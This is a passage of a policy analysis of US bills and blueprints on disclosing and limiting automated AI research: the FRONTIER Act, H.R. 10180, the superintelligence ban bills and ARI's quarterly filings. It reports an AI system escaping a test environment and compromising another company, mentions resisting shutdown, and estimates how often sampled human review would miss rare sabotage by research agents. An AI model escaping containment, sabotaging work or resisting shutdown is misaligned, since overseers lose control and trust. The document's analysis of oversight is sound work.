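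The maximum penalty for breaking the disclosure rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It applies only to the public model reports, not to the framework or the summaries on internal use. A company that lied in a summary might still violate the general federal criminal law against false statements to the government, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

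### What an IVO would do

The bill would require very large developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would assess whether a company's promises, governance and monitoring are good enough, whereas an annual auditor checks whether the company has kept its promises. The bill expressly extends the IVO's work to catastrophic risks from internal use.

The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it delivered a report on 1 March, the company would have until 15 March to explain how it would make the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether those steps were adequate. The company would have to send that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary by 31 March. It would also publish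 a redacted copy of the assessment. If the IVO decided between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a supplementary report.

This schedule suits automated research better than a yearly audit does, because an internal model can change a great deal in a few months. The IVO's standard is less reassuring. The IVO would judge risk mitigation "acceptable" if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company could count faster research among the benefits, so a more powerful research agent would increase both the benefits and the risk being weighed.

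Supporters of licensed private assessors argue that the government could not do the testing itself, since nobody yet has adequate tests. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece about the June draft, argues that the science of testing has to develop quickly. It notes that the best independent work comes from small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal right of access would help these groups.

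Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology doubts that access is enough. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her concern partly applies to the bill, which requires a company to respond to the IVO's recommendations but does not itself require the company to carry them out. Regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Without them, a company could continue as before after receiving an opinion that its safeguards were inadequate, unless the danger was imminent.

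The company would also choose and pay its assessor, subject to conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors instead, CalMatters reported in November.

### Stopping a model used inside a company

If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

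An order can apply to particular uses, so the Secretary could forbid a company to use a model for AI research but still allow the model to answer customers' questions. The order would also cover any later model that the company trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, such as one that learned mostly from data the suspended model wrote. It might not cover a successor if the suspended model had only written the training code and run the experiments, in which case the Secretary would have to name the successor separately.

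All this depends on somebody noticing the danger in time, but the bill does not require a company to disclose the share of its research done by AI agents, how much computing power they use, or how much of their work people review. An IVO could ask for these figures, and an applicant for a licence could include them among the metrics in its assessment plan. The Under Secretary could also issue regulations requiring them in the reports companies file after each assessment. These routes would reach only very large developers and depend on an official or an assessor choosing to use them. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed quarterly filings on research automation, which would make disclosure an explicit duty.

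### The dispute over preemption

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have preempted state laws on model development for three years. The July bill's preemption is narrower but has no end date. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

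The effect of this on existing state laws is uncertain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the June draft could displace all three state frontier laws, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a news report on objections to the draft, stated that it would not override them. The July wording is open to a similar dispute. Its ban on enforcing laws seems aimed at existing ones, but a state could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new".

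Obernolte defends preemption by arguing that companies need one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a Washington panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules fall especially hard on smaller businesses. That may be true of AI laws in general, but few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations.

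CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives little idea of what companies would save if Congress preempted three largely similar laws on catastrophic risk.

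Opponents fear that a weak federal law would block stronger state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", the Washington Examiner reported. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith. The three-year limit was in the June draft, so his objection applies with more force to a bill that has no limit.

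Research automation is a good test of these arguments because California may soon try to regulate it. CalMatters reported that Newsom's panel recommended that the state require developers to disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development, and that it allow limits on the use of AI to design AI. The July bill would probably block the disclosure rule if California justified it as a way to monitor catastrophic risk, which is the most natural justification. A limit on automated research might survive because it is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, which would leave California able to cap this research but unable to make companies report how much of it they do.

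The same recommendations strengthen the patchwork argument. The three state laws are now very similar, but the panel also wants California to shorten its deadline for incident reports to 48 hours, while New York and Illinois allow 72. A company could meet all three deadlines by working to the shortest. It would have more trouble if states required different measures of research automation, each with its own definition of an AI-led task.

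### Trahan's revision

On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

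The effect of the self-improvement duties would depend on wording that is not yet public. Lau and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement". Under a similar definition, a company whose staff approved each large training run might argue that it had nothing to disclose, even if AI agents did most of the work in between. Requiring companies to report the degree of automation, whatever it was, would avoid this problem.

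Trahan could add self-improvement to the annual compliance audit, in which case the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own policy on the subject. She could instead give the job to the IVOs, which would judge whether the policy was adequate, but only at very large developers.

A federal floor would protect a stronger California rule, but somebody would have to decide which rule was stronger. If Congress required companies to report the share of research tasks that agents lead, and California required them to report computing power, neither rule would plainly be more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide such cases. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let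 courts resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way, Keith reported.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

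The announcement does not mention automated research or self-improvement, but Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", a concern that applies during development as well as after release. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so they could still add duties on research automation. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will back federal AI rules that don't preempt stronger state laws.

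### Prospects in the new Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed H.R. 9925 in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Trahan would have to introduce her version as a new bill.

She would do so in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report, and a new cross-party caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen House members. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast, but that bill includes preemption, and OpenAI may not support one that lets stronger state laws stand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November, proposing mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and a possible wait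 of 60 to 90 days before powerful new models help develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

President Trump remains the main obstacle. Axios reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Floor preemption makes those votes harder to win from Republicans who, like Obernolte, wanted a federal bill largely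 to override state laws.

Even if Trump signed the bill, its requirements would take effect slowly. Under the July version, frameworks and compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, and IVO assessments a year after the first suitable IVO received its licence. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, argues that rules on recursive self-improvement need to be in place within nine months at most. His *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* cites evidence that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. Limits on computing power and judgement may well mean this happens later. But if the forecast is roughly right, the first federal reports would arrive after the change they were supposed to reveal, which is one reason Wiblin puts more hope in California.

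## The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act and the bills to halt self-improving AI

A much smaller federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), or H.R. 10180, could take effect sooner. It is four pages long, deals almost entirely with research automation and has no phase-in period. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026, according to PRIA's bill tracker page, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*. The bill sets terms that the government must insist on when it agrees to test a company's model, but it doesn't directly order developers to do anything.

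### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does that testing. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and Dinner (2026) describes the effects at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The bills and most commentary on them use the earlier name, CAISI.

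In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated its earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers give CAISI their models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not released to the public.

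The government already has regular access to unreleased models, but it mostly looks for dangers other than automated AI research. CAISI's page on the NIST website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of its focus and does not mention automated research. CAISI could probably add this subject without a new law.

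President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier AI keeps the arrangement voluntary. Under the order, the government requests early access to models, FedScoop reported, but mandatory licensing before release is ruled out, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A company that withholds its models from CAISI therefore risks displeasing the government but faces no penalty.

### What H.R. 10180 would change

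The bill would require NIST's director to assess, on an ongoing basis, trends in AI capabilities that might contribute to scientific breakthroughs, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. The director would use developers' disclosures under the bill and other information, so the requirement would apply even if no developer disclosed anything. The bill sets no deadline for these assessments and does not require the director to publish them or send them to Congress.

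The bill would also bar the director from signing a memorandum of understanding to test a frontier system before deployment unless the developer promises to disclose, on request, how much AI contributed to building that system. The director could, for example, request a metric of this AI use that the developer keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much of the use took place without human review, and the method behind the estimate.

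The method may be the most useful of these. Suppose a company estimates that people reviewed 40% of the code its agents wrote for a new model. The figure might count only code that an engineer read line by line, or it might also include code that an engineer approved after reading another AI system's summary. These provide very different levels of safety, and the director could not tell from the number alone which one the company meant.

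Each test would also have to examine whether the new system can do AI research autonomously, which would show how much it could help to build the next model. The disclosures would show how much AI helped to build the system being tested.

All these conditions bind NIST, but a company can still decline them. If a developer refused the new terms, CAISI could not sign a new memorandum even to test its model for cyber or biological dangers, and the government might know less than it does now. Anthropic and OpenAI seem unlikely to refuse, since they already publish some figures on research automation and benefit from a good relationship with Washington. A company that publishes no such figures might well refuse.

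A developer that doesn't measure its automation would have no metric to disclose. The director could still ask for an estimate, but the bill refers to disclosing information, and a company might reply that it has never made such an estimate. The director would therefore learn most from companies that measure their automation carefully, and other companies would have a small reason not to start measuring.

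The conditions apply only to tests before deployment, so a model that a developer builds for its own researchers might never reach CAISI. The bill restricts the agreements that the director may "enter into", so those already in force would probably continue unchanged. It also mentions only memorandums of understanding, while CAISI sometimes uses other kinds of agreement, such as the research agreement that NIST lists with the nonprofit OpenMined. PRIA's summary predicts that safety researchers and auditors would get clearer materials, but the disclosures would go to the director, who would have no duty to share them.

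In Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), Harrigan promotes the bill as a way to track automated research "without putting new mandates on American companies". Whitesides puts more weight on the danger. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, his office quotes his warning that small glitches can snowball when machines train machines, and notes that no federal agency had advance visibility into the July incident in which an AI system broke out of a test and compromised another company. His bill would not have provided that visibility, because it covers how a developer built a model, not what the developer is currently testing.

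There is still a reasonable case for starting this way. Researchers have no agreed measure of research automation, so a law that chose one now might choose the wrong one. NIST could collect several companies' metrics and methods and find out which are informative before Congress made any compulsory. Harrigan's sponsorship also shows that a Republican who dislikes mandates can support this approach, which matters while Trump can veto anything stronger. But NIST would learn only from companies that chose to take part, and those may be the ones with the least to hide.

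### The employees' letter and OpenAI's blueprint

Whitesides' office calls the bill a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement. In it, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Seeking the ability to slow down is a more modest request than seeking an immediate pause, but H.R. 10180 would still fall far short of meeting it.

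*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends other measures the government would need, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI, guidelines for managing the risks of rapid improvement in AI, and a consortium to develop verification technology. IFP divides the letter's argument into the claims that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. Disclosures under H.R. 10180 would provide evidence mainly on the first claim. A reader could see figures showing that agents do nearly all the research at a company and still think the risk is manageable or a pause is unworkable.

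OpenAI had already proposed a larger role for CAISI in a blueprint of 2 June 2026, which calls recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers, academics, security agencies and international partners on ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Developers would share their own measurements with CAISI, and those above certain capability thresholds would also have to undergo periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. The assessments would include highly capable internal deployments, so the blueprint would reach models that H.R. 10180 does not cover.

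Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers would also have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the most work. By contrast, the framework that Anthropic published eight days later would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

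Khan mainly objects that the measurements at the centre of the blueprint do not exist. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something the field cannot yet define "cannot bind anyone", and that if CAISI develops the methods with the companies, the companies will help decide what counts as dangerous. Khan also questions the need for a new industry of certified assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could assess them. OpenAI also wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks. If preemption came first, California's law could stop applying years before CAISI had anything to replace it with.

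This objection is strong against a duty to report "progress towards recursive self-improvement", which needs an agreed scale, but weaker against a duty to report simpler facts, such as how much computing power agents used or what share of the agents' work people read. Companies can report those facts now and attach their definitions, as H.R. 10180 would have them do. Early figures might not be comparable between companies, but they would show changes within each one.

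### Bills that would stop the work

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bills would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The sponsors argue in part that disclosure and promises have already failed. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful about it.

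The Standard reports that the pause in the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and its rules were in place. Government departments often have vacancies, so requiring full staffing could make the pause much longer than the time needed to write the rules. Opponents of AI development could also prolong the pause by delaying funding or appointments.

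The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet that description. According to The Standard, the House bill sets a higher bar and covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. Both definitions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity. The House bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which is the provision closest to research automation. On a broad reading, it could cover any good coding agent.

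The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the sponsors' summary includes a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports these details from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled logging,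 containment or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

A vague definition would do more damage in Khanna's bill than in a disclosure law, because a ban has to specify how much automation is illegal, while a disclosure law can cover any degree of it. If "recursively self-improve" covers a model that writes training code for its successor, the bill would outlaw ordinary work at Anthropic and OpenAI on the day it took effect. If it covers only a model that designs its successor without human help, the ban might affect nobody until a model could do that.

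Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 to collect evidence before Congress decides on permanent rules. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the U.S. Senate's bill text, the energy secretary would use the results to recommend a system of federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. The programme would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

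*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes the potential threat from automated AI research as serious and urgent enough for decisive action. It proposes a joint select committee of House and Senate members. The committee would not itself place duties on developers, but it could combine work that is now split among several committees. The FRONTIER Act went to House Energy and Commerce, while the ban bill went to House Oversight and Senate Commerce. If Congress gave it subpoena power, the joint committee could also demand figures on research automation without waiting for a new law.

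Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported in September that earlier AI committees and working groups had got no further than basic proposals and road maps. House Democrats were then considering a select committee of their own.

### Replies to the ban and pause

Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). He argues that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. In November he warned more broadly against development pauses and data-centre moratoriums in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), but backed more federal spending on safety research and support for CAISI.

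Castro accepts that advanced AI raises real questions, but his argument focuses on the downsides of a halt. He leaves open whether companies can keep control of their research agents, which is what worries Sanders and Casar. His support for CAISI suggests that people who oppose a pause could still agree to have the government measure research automation.

Critics also fear that a pause would weaken the United States against its competitors. Sanders and Casar propose international agreements and export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence, so their answer depends on foreign governments agreeing or on the export controls working even if they don't.

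Republican leaders have resisted much milder rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people building it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. This partly supports requiring disclosure, because one reason Congress knows less is that companies do not have to tell it more. Days later, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged their leaders to pass laws on AI oversight, security and transparency. A ban probably has far fewer supporters. When Sanders announced his, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said its level of support was unclear.

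### Enforcing a halt without disclosure

A pause on large training runs would be the easier kind of halt to police, because such runs need a great deal of hardware. If a modern AI chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a company with 10,000 of them would reach the House bill's threshold in

10^25 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. Few organisations have that many chips, and the chip makers and cloud companies know who they are. A company with 100,000 chips, however, could finish in about three days, and its data centre would look much the same from outside as one serving customers. Inspectors would need records from inside. The threat of prison would help, since a large run involves many employees and any of them could report it.

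A ban on self-improvement would be much harder to enforce by monitoring hardware. Companies can use the same servers to answer customers' questions or run research agents, and neither the number of chips nor the electricity bill would reveal a switch from one to the other. The enforcer would have to know what the agents were working on, which models they used and how closely people directed them. These are largely the facts that supporters of disclosure want companies to report.

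Both halt bills would create their own sources of this information, the Sanders and Casar bill through the new department's monitoring and the Khanna bill through resident auditors. But the Sanders and Casar pause would begin before the department was ready to monitor. In the meantime, prosecutors would depend on whistleblowers, companies' own statements and whatever the states were willing and able to share. Officials would also need to understand how automated research had worked before the pause to write sensible rules for ending it. An international halt would also require checks on foreign data centres, and IFP's recommendations treat the technology for such checks as something governments still have to develop.

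H.R. 10180 would not provide enough information for any of this, and a serious prospect of a ban could lead companies to disclose less under it. A company that expected Congress to outlaw self-improvement would have good reason to stop volunteering figures that might later show it had exceeded the legal limit. Congress would therefore do better to require disclosure before threatening a halt, or at least at the same time.

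## The ARI blueprint for quarterly filings on research automation

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) released *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, on 10 August 2026. It would require the largest developers to tell the government every three months how much of their research is done autonomously by AI systems and how closely people supervise that work. These filings would be compulsory, whereas H.R. 10180 would obtain such facts only from companies that want CAISI to test their models.

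The blueprint followed cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Rocco's announcement, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. ARI was still promoting disclosure in late October, when DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, linked ARI's framework to the work of the president's new AI task force. The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to make recommendations, and its head, Jay Clayton, has made incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Unlike incident reports, ARI's filings would also cover quarters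 in which nothing went wrong.

### Who would file, and why

The blueprint covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. It has no revenue test, so it would cover a laboratory that spends billions of dollars but sells nothing. Most of the FRONTIER Act would not apply to such a laboratory.

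The spending test would exempt few companies at present. If a chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, which is above the $100 million threshold. But because the test counts only training, a company that trained a large model two years ago and now spends most of its money running research agents might fall below the threshold while automating its research heavily.

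ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle as algorithms become more efficient, and eventually to replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The blueprint uses "deployment" to mean both internal and external use, so a company could not avoid its duties by using a model only internally.

The filings are part of a larger scheme in which the government would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Government examiners would check whether each framework meets them and whether the company follows it. A framework would have to cover five areas of risk, including automated AI research, and specify which test results or model behaviour would require the company to respond.

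The blueprint would also require quarterly filings, but only for automated research. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automated research can speed up the other dangers, perhaps faster than the government can update its standards, and that human oversight shrinks as automation grows. The filings would also provide evidence on whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or stalls, which should matter as much to people who expect a stall as to people who fear acceleration.

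### The SEC model

ARI took its timetable from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. These companies file a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year, with figures that investors can compare with earlier ones. If something important happens between these filings, they file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others, including cyberattacks, require one only if the company judges them material, which broadly means that a reasonable investor would consider them important.

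In ARI's version, a developer would file figures on research automation every quarter, and would also file within four business days of discovering a material change. This additional filing would include auditable measures of the increase in automation and describe any response the change had triggered under the developer's safety framework.

The main difference from a 10-Q is that ARI's filings would be confidential. Anyone can read a 10-Q, and investors, journalists and short sellers all have reasons to look for mistakes in it. Under ARI's blueprint, the public would get summaries of only one of the four categories of disclosure, the one on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The blueprint does not name the other three. The government would also publish an annual report combining the companies' figures.

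*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to existing SEC reporting than ARI does. It proposes an 8-K item for AI incidents, a standing section on AI in companies' annual reports, and reversing the 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting. The plan is meant to give investors useful information about how AI affects a business. But an investor might welcome the news that agents now do a third of a company's research and not ask who checks the work. ARI therefore seems right to design its filings for a safety regulator, even though fewer people would then check them.

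### What companies would measure

The main measure is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category. Companies would also report how much of the autonomous output humans review. They could supplement these figures, but not replace them, with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI systems had done.

ARI ranks the measures this way because an examiner can check some of them against records. Suppose an agent completes an experiment in three hours. The company's scheduling software records which chips the agent used and for how long, and an examiner can compare those logs with the filing. Converting the same work into researcher-hours requires someone to guess how long a person would have taken. One manager might say a day and another two weeks, and no record could show which was right. A company might also prefer a high estimate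 when raising money and a low one when talking to a regulator. METR's criticism of the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report shows how easily outsiders can dispute such evidence.

Self-estimates are still useful because they come closer to measuring how much faster research is going. Logs can show that agents used more chips this quarter than last, but not whether the agents achieved anything.

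The share of output that people examine also says little about how well they examine it. Each filing would therefore have to report the state of human review against a test of meaningful oversight, which includes four conditions:

- whether people can intervene in an AI system's outputs or actions, and actually do so, before these feed into wider research work;
- whether the volume and speed of the outputs still allow a supervisor to assess each separate action properly;
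- whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- whether the review procedures give people material control over the system's decisions.

The first condition would catch a company whose staff have the power to stop an agent but never use it. The second is very demanding if the regulator reads it literally. If agents produced 50,000 outputs in a quarter, such as code changes and experiment reports, and each took ten minutes to check properly, the checking would take about 8,300 hours, or 17 people working full time. A large developer could afford 17 reviewers, but its agents would probably produce far more than 50,000 outputs.

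The last two conditions depend mostly on judgement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that none of the metrics Anthropic and OpenAI have reported shows whether staff understand the automated work. ARI's third condition comes closer to showing this, but a supervisor can have complete records and still not understand what the agents did.

The blueprint does not set a pass mark or specify what happens if a company meets only three of the conditions. It would make it safer for a company to admit a failure. Companies would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone, and a company that found and corrected its own mistakes in good faith would be protected. An examiner could still use the admission as evidence that the company had broken its own framework.

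### An invented filing

Suppose a hypothetical company uses 1,000,000 accelerator-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) on research in a quarter. That equals about 460 chips running continuously, far fewer than a real frontier developer has. Agents use 180,000 of those hours without close human direction, so the autonomous share is 18%.

The breakdown by category could be more revealing than the total:

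| | Safety, evaluation and oversight | All other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Autonomous hours | 60,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Autonomous share | 60% | 13% | 18% |

At this company, agents do most of the safety testing but little of the other work. An official who saw only the total would miss this. It is probably the most important fact in the filing, because faults in the testing could hide faults everywhere else.

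Now suppose the agents produce 50,000 outputs, and reviewers choose 8% of them at random, or 4,000. If ten of the 50,000 contain a serious flaw, each flawed output has a 92% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all ten escape is

0.92^10 ≈ 0.43,

or about 43%. Even this assumes that a reviewer recognises a flaw every time one comes up. To bring the chance below 5%, the reviewers would have to read about 26% of the outputs.

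Random sampling works much better for common faults. If 1% of the outputs were flawed, reviewers could expect to see about 40 examples and would almost certainly notice the problem. An 8% review rate can therefore be adequate for finding sloppy work but poor for finding rare sabotage. At a review rate of 0.01%, the upper limit that Pistillo and colleagues give for dedicated safety review at OpenAI and Anthropic, random sampling would miss all ten flaws about 99.9% of the time.

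Reviewers may do much better than this if automated monitors point them to suspicious outputs, so a filing would have to explain how the company chose its sample. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company check the whole process afterwards by recording, for each defect it eventually found, how serious it was, how long it took to discover and what review it had already passed. If most of the serious defects had passed human review, a high review rate would give little assurance that review catches such defects.

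### When a change is material

Halfway through the next quarter, the company gives its agents more freedom, and the autonomous share jumps to 35%. If the change counts as material and the company discovers it on a Monday, the filing is due by Friday.

Without that filing, officials might have to wait for the company's next regular filing, which would be less informative because it would report an average for the whole quarter. If the company used equal amounts of computing power in the two halves of the quarter, that average would be 26.5%. The blueprint lets the regulator set the deadline for regular filings. If the regulator allowed 40 days, as the SEC does for the 10-Qs of larger listed companies, officials might not learn of a mid-November change until 9 February.

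It is harder to say whether the jump is material, because the blueprint does not define "material". It leaves details such as measurement rules to later regulation, and the regulator would presumably have to define this term too. A reasonable investor's opinion would not help much, for the reasons above.

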